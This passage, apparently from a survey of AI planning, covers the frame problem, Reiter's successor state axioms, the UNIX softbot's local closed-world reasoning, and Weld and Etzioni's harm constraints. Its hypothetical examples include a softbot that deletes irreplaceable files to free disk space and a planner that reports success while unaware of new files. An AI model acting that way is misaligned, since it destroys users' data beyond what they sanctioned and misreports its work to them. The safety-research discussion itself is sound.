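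Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes as extensions in default logic, and again in McDermott's logic. Changing the notation for time did not help. The conflict surprised them because they had used only one kind of default, that events are normal. In the Professor Jones example, two different rules lead to conflicting conclusions about chairs, but here the conflict comes from applying the same rule at different times. If the gun stays loaded, the person dies, and if the person stays alive, the gun must have become unloaded, so assuming that unmentioned things stay unchanged does not settle which things do.

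The 1971 STRIPS program would not have had this difficulty. An operator for waiting has nothing to add or delete, so the program would carry "the gun is loaded" into the next model before applying the operator for the shot. It always works forwards in time and never compares whole histories. The logical versions had left out this ordering, which nobody had thought to state as an axiom.

The paper won a prize at the 1986 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the revised journal version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, appeared in 1987. McDermott had for years promoted the wider effort to write common sense in logic, but he became more pessimistic about it. In McDermott (1987), he reported "with special pain" that his conclusions about its progress were mostly negative.

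### Preferring later changes

Yoav Shoham proposed restoring the ordering by choosing the models in which abnormality occurs as late as possible. This criterion selects the expected outcome, in which the only abnormal event is the shot, over the other outcome, in which it is the earlier wait. Lifschitz reached a similar result with pointwise circumscription, in which a program minimises abnormality one event at a time, in an order its author specifies.

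Hanks and McDermott accepted that these methods gave the right answer here, but doubted that they vindicated the original idea. Circumscription was supposed to provide a simple rule that did not depend on the problem. Now someone had to decide on other grounds which models were right, and then find a circumscription formula that selected them. Hanks and McDermott considered the preference for late changes the real theory, and thought such formulas usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations" to it.

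The preference for late changes isn't always right either. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. The preference also causes trouble when a change has definitely occurred. If the person with the gun waits twice and then finds it empty, a program with this preference will place the unloading in the second wait, although the evidence fits the first equally well.

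McCarthy discussed a related case in his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), written about an earlier report by Hanks and McDermott. Night normally lasts until dawn. A program could assume that everything persists and treat dawn as an abnormality, or its description of night could include when night ends. McCarthy's intuition was that any definite knowledge should go into the description. This makes the default more accurate but requires someone to have that knowledge.

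### From abnormal events to causes

Other researchers minimised causes instead of change, an approach that *Solving the Frame Problem* calls causal minimisation. In one version, the programmer lists general causal laws, such as that loading the gun causes it to be loaded and that shooting causes death if the gun is loaded. The program assumes that there are no other causes and that a fact changes only when something causes it to.

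This removes the conflict between the gun staying loaded and the person staying alive. In the original axioms, shooting was abnormal only if the gun was loaded, so a model could avoid that abnormality by unloading the gun. But the law about shooting is true whether or not the gun is loaded or ever fired, so unloading the gun doesn't remove that law. Unloading it during the wait would also require an extra law, that waiting causes guns to unload, so the program can reject it.

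Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, built on work by Andrew Haas to show how to use complete lists of causes in ordinary logic. The situation calculus is the logic of actions and situations that McCarthy introduced in 1963 and developed with Hayes in 1969. Schubert's method, explanation closure, requires an axiom for each kind of change, listing every action that could explain it. For example, if a wall can change colour only when somebody paints or wallpapers it, and nobody has done either, its colour has not changed. The axiom rules out walking, talking and every other action as explanations without having to list them.

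### The successor state axiom

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined explanation closure with the listed effects of actions to get a single axiom for each fluent. For a fluent $F$, let $\gamma_F^{+}(a,s)$ be the condition under which action $a$ makes $F$ true in situation $s$, and let $\gamma_F^{-}(a,s)$ be the condition under which it makes $F$ false. For any action that is possible in $s$, the successor state axiom is

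$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a,s) \lor \big[F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^{-}(a,s)\big]$$

In words, $F$ is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. The same action must never make $F$ both true and false.

A textbook draft by Brachman and Levesque (2003) uses the example of a fragile object, which breaks if someone drops it and becomes whole if someone repairs it. These effects alone don't determine whether painting the object breaks it. If dropping and repairing are the only actions that affect whether an object is broken, the successor state axiom rules this out: an object is broken after an action if and only if it was fragile and the action was dropping it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

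In the Yale problem, loading is the only action that affects whether the gun is loaded, and shooting is the only one that affects whether the person is alive. As in the original axioms, firing the gun does not empty it:

$$loaded(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow a = load \lor loaded(s)$$

$$alive(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow alive(s) \land \neg\big[a = shoot \land loaded(s)\big]$$

A program can answer the question by working backwards, a method known as regression:

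1. The last action is shooting, so the person is alive in $S_3$ if and only if the person is alive and the gun is not loaded in $S_2$.
2. The action before that is waiting, which is neither loading nor shooting, so both conditions are the same in $S_2$ as in $S_1$.
3. The first action is loading, so the gun is loaded in $S_1$.
4. The person is therefore not alive in $S_3$.

The history in which the gun unloads itself contradicts the first axiom. The conclusion follows in classical logic, so there is no need to rank models or compare extensions.

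Reiter's method also needs far fewer axioms. With explicit frame axioms, a domain with 50 actions, 200 fluents and four changes per action needs 9,800 of them. Reiter's method needs 200 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, which together list 200 effects. It also needs 50 axioms that state when each action is possible.

Inferring what stays the same can still take time. Thielscher (1999) argues in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that successor state axioms solve the representational part of the frame problem but leave an inferential part, which his own formalism addresses. If the person with the gun waits 100 times, a program computing the final values of all 200 fluents may have to apply successor state axioms 20,000 times to establish that nothing has changed.

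### The list of causes

Reiter's subtitle calls his method "a simple solution (sometimes)". In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, Schubert explains that the method applies when the known effects cover every way the relevant changes can come about, which he calls the "Generalized Completeness Assumption". The formula provides no way to check this assumption. It turns a list of causes into a definition of when a fluent changes, so the definition is false if the modeller has forgotten a cause.

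The axiom doesn't require complete knowledge of facts. Suppose we don't know whether the gun was loaded at the start, and nobody loads it afterwards. After a wait and a shot, a closed-world planner that found no entry for "loaded" would conclude that the person is alive. With Reiter's axioms, the person is alive if and only if the gun was not loaded at the start, so we can't tell which is the case. These axioms apply the closed-world assumption to causes instead of facts, so they still assume that the modeller knows all the relevant causes.

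Assuming that all causes are known can be harder to justify than assuming that all facts are listed. An airline can check its timetable, but there is no list of everything that could unload a gun. A bystander might remove the cartridge during the wait. In their slides, Brachman and Levesque include the lack of hidden outside actions and unnamed events among the limitations of the basic situation calculus. The modeller can add an action for the bystander, but the program must then know whether the bystander performed it. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) still describes the situation calculus as a language in which all changes are due to named actions.

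Even a named action may have an uncertain effect. If the gun sometimes jams, the model may contain no condition that determines whether a particular shot will kill. Craig Boutilier and Nir Friedman developed a solution similar to Reiter's for nondeterministic actions, but found that they had to give up some of the main intuitions behind his.

Successor state axioms also handle unexpected observations less well than defaults do. Suppose the shooter checks the gun after waiting and finds it empty. Adding this observation to Hanks and McDermott's axioms leaves only the model in which waiting unloaded the gun, so it follows that the intended victim will survive. Adding it to Reiter's axioms produces a contradiction, because they imply that the gun is still loaded. Some other part of the system has to determine whether the observation is mistaken, an action went unrecorded, or the list of causes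 is incomplete.

If the modeller then adds a cause, such as a bystander unloading the gun, the axiom for "loaded" has to change. A program can derive the new axiom from the longer list of effects, but a conclusion that followed from the old axiom may not follow from the new one. Treating the list of causes as complete is the nonmonotonic step, since reasoning with a fixed set of successor state axioms is monotonic.

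A planner cannot consider a cause that is missing from its model, but that cause can still change the state of the gun. If the model contains no action for removing the cartridge, a planner whose goal is to make the gun safe cannot consider removing it, even if the robot it controls could easily do so. If somebody else loads the gun and the model isn't updated, the planner will still treat the gun as empty, and its axioms will imply that pulling the trigger is harmless.

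## The UNIX softbot and local closed-world information

Reiter's successor state axioms let a planner leave a starting fact unknown, such as whether the gun was loaded. A program that works in a real computer system starts with nearly every fact unknown, but it can find out many of them by running commands. In the early 1990s, Oren Etzioni, Daniel Weld and colleagues at the University of Washington built such a program and called it a softbot, short for software robot. It sent text commands to the UNIX operating system and used Internet services such as e-mail, file transfer and directories of people.

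The softbot's planner, XII (for "eXecution and Incomplete Information"), used local closed-world information instead of the closed-world assumption. It kept a record of each specific matter on which its knowledge was complete, such as the files in one directory.

### Every Mitchell, every file

In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) discuss the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". If the softbot's database contains one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University and the softbot assumes that there are no others, it sends him the memos, which may be confidential and meant for someone else. Etzioni and Weld rejected the closed-world assumption because the softbot's knowledge of people on the Internet is "bound to be radically incomplete".

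The same problem arises within a single file system. A classical planner given the goal of write-protecting every file in /tex replaces "every file" with the files named in its model and protects each one. If the planner has not yet listed the contents of /tex, its model may contain no files there, and the planner will immediately report that it has achieved the goal.

Dropping the assumption entirely also causes problems. If every missing fact counts as unknown, the planner can protect a hundred files and still be unable to prove that no others exist. It also has to store false facts explicitly, and the list of file names that do not occur in /tex is endless. In *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*, Shaked and Weld (2003) wrote that for an agent on the Internet the open-world assumption "leads to paralysis".

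Such a planner also can't tell when more searching is pointless. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, give the example of a softbot that must find an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than 80 dollars. It contacts the airline, which provides information on all its flights, and finds no such fare. That should end the search, but a planner with no record that the airline's answer was complete will go on to try travel agents. One agency may appear in several directories with several phone numbers, so the softbot may contact it repeatedly. Each enquiry can require a plan of its own, and the wasted work can grow exponentially with the length of these plans.

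### Two databases

XII stored facts as true or false in one database and recorded in a second where the first was complete. *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (Golden, Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes this approach as a "middle position". Database researchers were working on similar ideas, and *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* traces local forms of the closed-world assumption to work by Motro in 1989.

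The closed-world assumption worked for SHRDLU's blocks because the facts true in its world, $W$, were all in its database, $D$. Local closed-world information makes the same claim about a single formula $\Phi$:

$$W_\Phi \subseteq D$$

where $W_\Phi$ contains only those facts in $W$ that make some instance of $\Phi$ true. If $\Phi$ is "file $f$ is in /tex", then $W_\Phi$ is the true list of the directory's contents, and the claim is that the planner has all of it. The claim has no bearing on any other directory.

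Suppose the softbot runs the UNIX command "ls -a", which lists all the files in a directory, and finds paper.tex and proofs.tex in /tex. XII adds both facts to the first database. To the second, it adds the formula that its knowledge of which files are in /tex is complete. When it later needs the value of a statement, it looks in the first database, and if it finds no entry there, it checks whether the second database covers the statement:

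| Statement | First database | Second database | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| paper.tex is in /tex | true | not needed | true |
| foo is in /tex | no entry | complete for files in /tex | false |
| foo is in /papers | no entry | nothing about /papers | unknown |
| paper.tex is 100 characters long | no entry | nothing about lengths | unknown |

A single formula therefore replaces an infinite list of negative facts about /tex. Before the listing, the softbot did not know whether the statement about foo was true. Golden and colleagues stressed that the softbot has run a command that provides the complete list, so it is not assuming a closed world here.

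XII's operator for "ls -a" has preconditions, such as the softbot being in the right directory and having permission to read it. The operator's effect applies to every file in the directory, so XII automatically infers that the listing gives it complete knowledge of which files are there. The programmer doesn't have to state this in each operator. Some commands give complete information about a single value. A file has only one word count, so once the softbot has counted the words in paper.tex, it knows that any other count is false.

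The planner can also combine its records. If it has complete lists of Smith's files and of the files in /tex, it can work out which files in /tex belong to Smith without running another command.

The request about Mitchell works the same way. The softbot runs the "finger" command, which finds all the Mitchells at Carnegie Mellon, and records that it has all of them. If there are several, it asks the user to choose. If the user leaves out the university, a complete list would require searching the entire Internet, so the softbot first estimates the effort involved and then asks the user for Mitchell's workplace, city or field.

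### How an action destroys completeness

Looking at a directory can only add to the softbot's knowledge, but an action that changes the directory can also make a record of completeness false. Suppose the softbot knows both which files are in /tex and how long each one is:

- If it compresses paper.tex, it no longer knows that file's length. The list of files is still complete, but the record that it knows every length is false and XII has to remove it.
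- If it moves a new file into /tex, XII adds the file to the list, which stays complete. But it may not know the new file's length, and in that case the record about lengths is false again.
- If it moves a file out, both records remain true, because it still knows the lengths of the files that are left.
- If it deletes every file in /tex, it has complete information about the contents whatever it knew before.

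XII had to anticipate such losses while planning. Suppose one part of a plan lists the lengths of all files in /papers and another part compresses a file there. If the compression comes between the listing and the step that uses the lengths, the plan fails. XII can schedule the compression before the listing or after the step that uses the lengths. It can also add a step to ensure that the compressed file is not in /papers when the plan uses the lengths. When the threat comes from a new file, XII can also look up that file's length.

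XII had two main methods for goals about "all files". The simpler was to find a single command that covered them all. For example, one UNIX command makes every file in a directory readable by a group of users, and the softbot could run it without knowing which files the directory contained, or whether it contained any. XII then had to make sure that no later step added an unreadable file.

The other method was to get complete information first. To print all the files in /papers, XII plans and runs a listing, then plans a print command for each file it has found and runs them. It cannot write the whole plan in advance because it doesn't know how many print commands it needs until it has listed the files. XII therefore alternates between planning and acting, whereas SHRDLU finished its plan before moving its hand.

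### The 1994 experiment

XII used its records to skip observations that could not provide anything new. Before considering ways to find something out, it checked whether its information on the matter was already complete, and if so it ignored every command that would gather that information. It checked again during planning, because it might start with an unspecified directory and choose /tex only later, making a record about /tex relevant. It checked once more just before running such a command.

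Golden and colleagues tested the softbot with and without local closed-world information on two sets of UNIX problems. Most were simple searches, such as finding a file that has more than 5,000 words and contains the word "theorem", and some involved moving files:

| Problems | Local closure | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | with | 420 | 55 | 109 |
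| 22, of which 13 solvable | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | with | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14, all solvable | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

On the first set, local closure reduced the number of executed steps by a factor of 13 and the time by a factor of nearly 9. On the second, it reduced them by factors of about 2.5 and 1.7. In a typical file search, local closure eliminated 16 redundant directory listings and six unnecessary checks of the current directory.

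The difference between the sets probably comes from the nine unsolvable problems in the first. The softbot could use local closure to establish that no file met the description, and then give up. Without local closure, Golden and colleagues reported, it conducted a massive search "in a forlorn hope" of observing something that would satisfy the goal. It failed to finish eight problems in the first set and one in the second within the 100 CPU-second limit, but finished them all with local closure.

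The time limit makes the totals harder to interpret. If they count each unfinished problem as 100 seconds, the eight unfinished problems account for 800 of the 966 seconds in the first set, and a longer limit would have made the contrast larger. In the second set, the other 13 problems took about 60 seconds without local closure, while all 14 took 94 seconds with it. So on problems the softbot could solve anyway, keeping the records may have saved little time or even added some. Golden and colleagues put the overhead at less than 15 per cent for each plan explored.

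The softbot also kept its databases from one problem to the next, so a listing it made for one search could shorten later searches. This is realistic for an assistant that works in the same file system every day, but I expect smaller savings on an isolated task.

*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni and colleagues, 1997) reported a much larger effect, with the softbot executing a hundredth as many actions and XII speeding up correspondingly. This is consistent with the earlier factors of 13 and 2.5, which come from two small sets of file problems. The later figure describes the Internet Softbot, and an agent with more sources to consult has more pointless enquiries to avoid. The 1994 time limit also capped how many steps the softbot could waste on any one problem.

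In the 1997 paper's measurements, an inference took about 2 milliseconds on average and an update about 1.2. The method was sound, meaning that it drew only conclusions its records supported, but it was incomplete and sometimes left a statement unknown when the records would have settled it. Etzioni and colleagues considered the incompleteness harmless in practice because the method made over 99 per cent of the desired inferences.

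### A colleague saves a file

XII's guarantees depended on the assumptions that everything in its databases was correct and that nothing changed without the databases being updated. Golden and colleagues described the second assumption as the world changing more slowly than XII plans and acts.

Suppose a colleague saves notes.tex in /tex just after the softbot has listed the directory. The first database has no entry for the new file, and the second still records the list as complete, so XII treats "notes.tex is in /tex" as false. If its goal is to write-protect every file, it protects the two it has recorded and reports success. It doesn't check for new files, because its records make another listing redundant. An open-world planner without such records would have treated the statement as unknown and might have listed the directory again.

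The working softbot relied less on its beliefs being correct than the planner's theory did. It attached expiry times to its beliefs, including those about completeness, and it could recover from errors caused by wrong information. An expiry time limits how long a mistake can last but doesn't prevent one, because a colleague can still save a file a second after the softbot lists a directory.

Acting before the plan is complete carries another risk, since some commands are irreversible. Golden and colleagues illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man has to open one of two doors and dies if he picks the one with the tiger. Opening the other door is a successful plan, but he can't find out which door that is without opening one. A softbot that deletes a file while exploring may likewise make its goal unachievable. The alternative is to plan for every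 possible observation in advance. Golden and colleagues thought this appropriate for critical domains with irreversible actions, but found the exponential increase in planning time daunting.

Searching for plans remained difficult even with local closure. Shaked and Weld wrote in 2003 that XII and its successor Puccini had shown the techniques could work in principle. In practice, the planners needed search rules written for each domain and did not scale well. Shaked and Weld hoped to borrow methods from faster classical planners, which estimate how hard a goal is by finding which facts could become true after one step, two steps and so on. In a classical planner, this calculation stops when no new facts appear. When a directory listing can reveal any number of new files, the calculation may never stop, so the planner needs another rule for when to stop calculating and start looking.

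### One exception spoils the record

XII could record its knowledge of a formula as complete only if that knowledge covered every instance. Babaian and Schmolze (2000) objected in *PSIPLAN* that one unknown instance therefore forces the planner to discard everything it knows about the others.

In their example, the agent knows that a.ps is a PostScript file in /tex and that fig is also in /tex, but not what format fig has. It also knows that no other file in /tex is a PostScript file. XII's notation can't express this. The claim "I know which files in /tex are PostScript" is false because of fig, and without it the agent has no compact way to record that the remaining files are not PostScript. PSIPLAN can state the negative information and list the exceptions:

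$$[\neg PS(x) \lor \neg In(x, \text{/tex})] \;\text{ except }\; x = \text{a.ps},\; x = \text{fig}$$

Under the formula, no $x$ other than a.ps and fig is both a PostScript file and in /tex. The formula leaves open whether those two files are, but separate facts settle this for a.ps. The agent can now work out that the format of fig is the only thing it doesn't know about the PostScript files in /tex.

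The exceptions also have to change as the agent acts. Suppose fig starts in another directory, so that "fig is not PostScript or fig is not in /tex" is true because fig is elsewhere. When the agent moves fig into /tex, the second half becomes false. If the agent kept the old sentence, it would infer that fig is not PostScript, although it has never checked. The same problem arose in the 1971 STRIPS program with "Box 2 or Box 3 is at c". PSIPLAN makes fig an exception by removing the part of the formula that was true only because of fig's old location, and it keeps the rest.

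In 2006, Babaian and Schmolze gave a similar example set in a warehouse. A robot knows all the fragile items in box B, and somebody asks it to move a cup there from another box. If the robot doesn't know whether the cup is fragile, XII's method discards the record for box B, so the robot no longer knows that countless other things are not fragile items in that box. If the record can list the cup as an exception, the robot is unsure only about the cup.

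Precise records also reduce how much the robot has to check. Suppose it has to identify all containers of fragile goods bound for Boston. It knows that only B and possibly C contain fragile goods, and that C is going to Chicago. It only has to check where B is going. Babaian and Schmolze used a planner of this kind in Writer's Aid, a program that finds and downloads papers and bibliographic records for an author.

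PSIPLAN's reasoning takes polynomial time, and it is complete as long as there are more objects than its formulas mention. It achieves this by letting an agent record only simple facts and negative statements of the kind above. Unlike the 1971 STRIPS program, it therefore can't represent that a box is in one of two rooms.

The two groups disagree about whether XII's incompleteness matters. Babaian and Schmolze argued that a planner built on incomplete reasoning is itself incomplete, and that it can make up for this by looking, but only when a suitable command exists and takes little effort to run. Etzioni and colleagues could answer with their figure of over 99 per cent. In a UNIX file system, where checking the format of fig takes a moment, the practical loss is probably small. In a warehouse, where the robot may have to open a box to learn what is in it, exceptions matter more. The 99 per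 cent figure also comes from the softbot's own tests, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

### What a drone has seen

Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas (2000) took a different approach to incompleteness in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*. They defined local closure by McCarthy's circumscription, which usually takes a lot of computation. They restricted the formulas describing local closure to a class for which a program can turn the circumscribed theory into an ordinary database query and answer it in polynomial time. Their method is complete within that class, which allows some uses of "not" and "or".

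Their example is a drone with a camera pointed at region r3, which contains the smaller regions r1 and r2. The closure states that the drone has seen every moving vehicle in r3 unless the vehicle is grey. There are four cars:

| Car | Colour | Region | Moving? | Has the drone seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | blue | r1 | yes | yes |
| c2 | grey | r2 | yes | unknown |
| c3 | green | r1 | unknown | unknown |
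| c4 | yellow | r4 | yes | unknown |

The last three answers are "unknown" and not "no" because another sensor might have picked up those cars.

Doherty and colleagues proved that their method yields every conclusion that the softbot's method does, and they argued that it also covers PSIPLAN's formulas. But these comparisons apply only to an unchanging world. Doherty's group had not yet worked out how to update the records when the drone or anything else acts, while XII and PSIPLAN could both update theirs for the planner's own actions.

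Their definition also includes domain closure and unique names. They motivated the work with a drone that keeps encountering new objects, yet someone has to add a newly sighted car to the vocabulary before the program can reason about it. PSIPLAN, by contrast, allows for infinitely many objects that have no names in the database. This problem is more pressing for robots that encounter unknown physical objects.

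### Who closes the world?

In the airline database and the blocks world, a person vouched that the information was complete before the program began. With XII, the agent established completeness itself by looking, one directory at a time, and its own actions could undo that completeness. The softbot could therefore treat foo as absent from /tex but unknown in /papers, a distinction that neither a fully closed nor a fully open world allows.

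XII still depended on a programmer for part of the closure. It treated its list of the files in /tex as complete because the programmer had written an operator specifying that "ls -a" reports every file. Without "-a", the command leaves out files whose names begin with a dot. If the programmer had attached the same operator to plain "ls", the softbot would have recorded incomplete lists as complete and ignored the hidden files. The programmer no longer has to know what is in the directory, only what the command reports. A description of the command is much easier to get right and stays correct when the files change.

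Local closure cut the softbot's executed steps from 724 to 55. It removed attempts to find out things the softbot already knew, which Golden and colleagues wanted to avoid because they used a lot of resources. The rule did not restrict commands that change or delete files, and it even let the softbot take on goals that an open-world planner could not complete, such as printing everything in a directory. A later robotics paper, *Semantic Task Planning for Service Robots in Open World* (2020), likewise observes that planners for open worlds "often need to find a way to close the world", and treats this as a requirement for finding plans.

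When the softbot compressed a file, it lost its local closure on file lengths and became free to look them up again. If local closure had been a restraint, losing it should have made the softbot stop. Etzioni and Weld knew that a softbot told to free disk space might delete irreplaceable files, and they proposed separate safety rules to prevent this.

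## Explicit limits on harm in Weld and Etzioni's First Law paper

Local closed-world records saved the softbot from pointless searches but did not stop it from destroying files. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, imagined a user telling a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The softbot does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files without backing them up to tape. In their other example, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

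The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, even when ordered to. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version that a planner could check. They set out to limit what a planner's actions do, whereas researchers in the earlier cases closed a planner's world to save work or to justify ordinary conclusions.

### Two constraints and their priority

Weld and Etzioni chose to limit harm with constraints that any acceptable plan must satisfy. They also considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world, but the planner would then have to look for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine all of them. Another option was to make the agent prove that each action was harmless, which they thought intractable.

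The first, dont-disturb, is for conditions that the agent must never violate. Let $W_0$ describe the initial state and $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th action of a plan with $n$ actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every choice $\theta$ of objects for the variables in $C$,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta$$

In words, every instance of $C$ that is true at the start must still be true after each step.

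The second, restore, makes the agent clean up after itself. It applies only when the plan is finished, and the goal $G$ can override it:

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; \big(W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta\big)$$

A softbot with the constraint restore(compressed($f$)) can uncompress a file to print it, but must then compress it again. If the user asks it to leave the file uncompressed, the softbot obeys. But if the user asks it to free disk space, and it can do so only by deleting files that a dont-disturb constraint protects, it must refuse. So dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over restore.

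Neither constraint requires the agent to fix violations that existed before it acted. If the softbot must not disturb the read protection on Gore's files, and one of them is already readable, it can leave that file readable. This also keeps the constraints from contradicting one another, since a plan with no actions satisfies all of them.

The planner satisfies restore by first finding a plan for the goal and then adding steps to clean up. This can fail if, in the first phase, the planner chooses an action that makes a permanent mess when another action would have made none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and they pointed out that most actions in file systems and kitchens are reversible.

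### Four repairs for a deletion

Weld and Etzioni protected the files with this constraint:

$$\text{dont-disturb}\big(written.to.tape(f) \lor isa(f, file)\big)$$

Every file must be on tape or still exist. Suppose the planner considers the UNIX command "rm paper.tex", which deletes paper.tex. It compares the command's effect with the constraint and finds a violation if the file is not on tape. There are four possible repairs:

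| Repair | What the planner does | Result for "rm paper.tex" |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the action because its effect was already true at the start | Fails, because paper.tex existed at the start |
| Confront | Makes sure that the condition for a conditional effect is false | Fails, because the deletion is unconditional |
| Evade | Makes another part of the constraint true | Works if the softbot copies paper.tex to tape |
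| Refuse | Rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal | Protects the file, but may leave the disk too full |

The first two repairs work for other commands. If the softbot creates a temporary file and then deletes it, the planner can disavow the deletion because the file did not exist at the start. A command that empties a directory deletes paper.tex only if the file is in that directory, so the planner can confront the threat by moving the file out first.

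Each check takes time $O(ec)$, where $e$ is the number of literals (simple statements or their negations) in the action's effects and $c$ is the number in the constraint. The check for "rm paper.tex" is trivial because the action has one effect and the constraint has two literals. It is harder to predict how the checks affect the whole search, because refusing actions leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, or may never stop.

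Other planners use related constraints. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) requires a stated condition to be false throughout the plan. This is stricter than dont-disturb, because no plan is acceptable if the condition is true at the start. *R-HTN* (2026) distinguishes agents that ignore built-in directives from agents that heed them. The latter may detect that they are in a forbidden zone, predict that their plan will lead there, or find another plan that reaches the goal without entering the zone.

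### A backup missing from the model or the goal

Weld and Etzioni made the standard assumptions of classical planning, including complete information about the initial state, but still needed a separate constraint to protect the files. Two versions of the example show why. Suppose the disk is 92 per cent full, and deleting paper.tex, the only file large enough to matter, would bring it down to 89 per cent.

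In the first version, the model contains file names, sizes and disk use but nothing about backups. The planner returns the one-step plan "rm paper.tex". In the model, this plan only frees space, and the user cannot write the constraint about tapes because the model has no symbol for them. The user could forbid all deletions, but this would also protect files that have backups.

In the second version, the model records that paper.tex is not on tape and includes an operator for copying files there. The goal still mentions only disk use. The planner can delete the file at once or copy it first. It correctly predicts that deleting it at once will leave no copy, but the goal gives it no reason to prefer the longer plan. Adding the constraint solves the problem in this version.

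A planner cannot protect what its model leaves out, and it has no reason to protect what its goal leaves out.

The closed-world assumption doesn't by itself give the planner a reason to protect a file. Whether it makes the planner more cautious depends on how the programmer expresses the facts. Suppose the user has added a constraint on deleting files, but nobody has recorded whether paper.tex has a backup. If the constraint requires a file to be "written to tape" before deletion, the missing entry counts as false, so the planner copies the file before deleting it. If the constraint instead protects only files listed as "irreplaceable", the missing entry again counts as false, but the planner treats the file as replaceable and deletes it.

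The constraint also can't protect an object that is missing from the model. If a colleague saves notes.tex after the softbot has listed the directory, the softbot can copy every file it knows about to tape and still lose notes.tex when it deletes the directory.

In the 2022 position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise discuss both kinds of omission. They observe that people have often built a planning model and its goal together, so the model covers little besides what the goal requires. If a program learns the model from data, the person writing the goal may not know which fluents the model contains or what they refer to. That person may also expect the planner to fill in the goal with common sense, as a human assistant would.

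A learned model could also help, because it may contain fluents for side effects that the user never considered. But an omission from the goal is easier to repair than an omission from the model. If the model contains a fluent for a broken vase, the user can add "do not break the vase" to the goal, but if the model also wrongly implies that the robot cannot break the vase, a plan that satisfies the longer goal according to the model may still break it.

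### When the information is incomplete

The method in the First Law paper depends on the model in the same way. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent had complete and correct information about the initial state, that it was the only cause of change, and that its actions had predictable effects. They also required each action's description to list every change explicitly. This let them avoid the ramification problem, the difficulty of working out an action's indirect effects.

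In the two-room example, a dont-disturb constraint on the office lamp would not keep the light on. The push operator does not mention the lamp's cord, so the planner would find no violation.

Missing information about the initial state causes another problem, because the definition protects only conditions that follow from $W_0$. If the softbot does not know whether one of Gore's files is read-protected, the file's protection does not follow from $W_0$, so the constraint would not prevent the softbot from removing that protection. A more cautious definition would also protect conditions that might be true.

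Weld and Etzioni knew this was a serious limitation, because their own softbot worked with incomplete information. They ended by asking how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information, and called this the most important of their open questions. They also noted that the obvious answer, making the agent responsible for preventing other people's harmful actions, might leave it spending all its time checking for danger instead of doing useful work.

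### Fewer changes or fewer obstacles

A user who writes dont-disturb constraints has to know what needs protecting. In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues tried to reduce this burden in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. They called goal underspecification an apparently overlooked topic in classical planning and did not cite the 1994 paper. They defined a side effect as any change a plan makes that the goal did not explicitly prescribe.

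Their simplest method is to find a plan that changes as few fluents as possible, apart from those the goal requires. After the planner reaches the goal, it performs a bookkeeping action for each remaining fluent. The action adds a penalty of one if the fluent's value differs from its original value and zero otherwise, so an ordinary cost-minimising planner can find the plan with the fewest side effects.

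A plan that makes fewer changes can do more harm. In the second version of the disk example, deleting paper.tex changes one fluent that is not in the goal. Copying it to tape first changes two, because "paper.tex is on tape" becomes true. The method would therefore select the plan that loses the file. Klassen and colleagues acknowledged that the method does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and suggested that a designer could give some changes more weight.

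Their other methods measure how a plan affects other agents. Suppose $H$ is a list of goals that other agents might pursue next, with a weight $w$ for each. The planner minimises

$$\sum_{(G',\,i)\,\in\,H} w(G', i)\; I\big(\text{agent } i \text{ can no longer reach } G'\big)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If $H$ includes the user's goal of having paper.tex on disk, and the user can retrieve files from tape, deletion alone costs a point. Making a copy first costs nothing. A third method tries to preserve particular ways of reaching the goals, so that others don't have to change their plans.

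Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on several small problems. In one, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain, but neither can cross the oil. The truck can remove the oil from up to three squares.

| Planning method | Facts changed outside the goal | Animals' goals blocked, out of 3 | Planning time in seconds |
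|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Fewest changed facts | 13 | 3 | 20.2 |
| Fewest blocked goals | not reported | 1 | 38.0 |

Minimising changes left all three goals blocked, while protecting the goals directly saved two of them. On some other problems, minimising changes also reduced the number of blocked goals, so the result depends on the domain. All the methods took at least ten times as long as standard planning. They also needed someone to list the relevant possible goals, and a model that could represent the harm. If the truck's model had no fluent for oil, even the direct route would appear to have no effect on the animals.

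### Asking what may change

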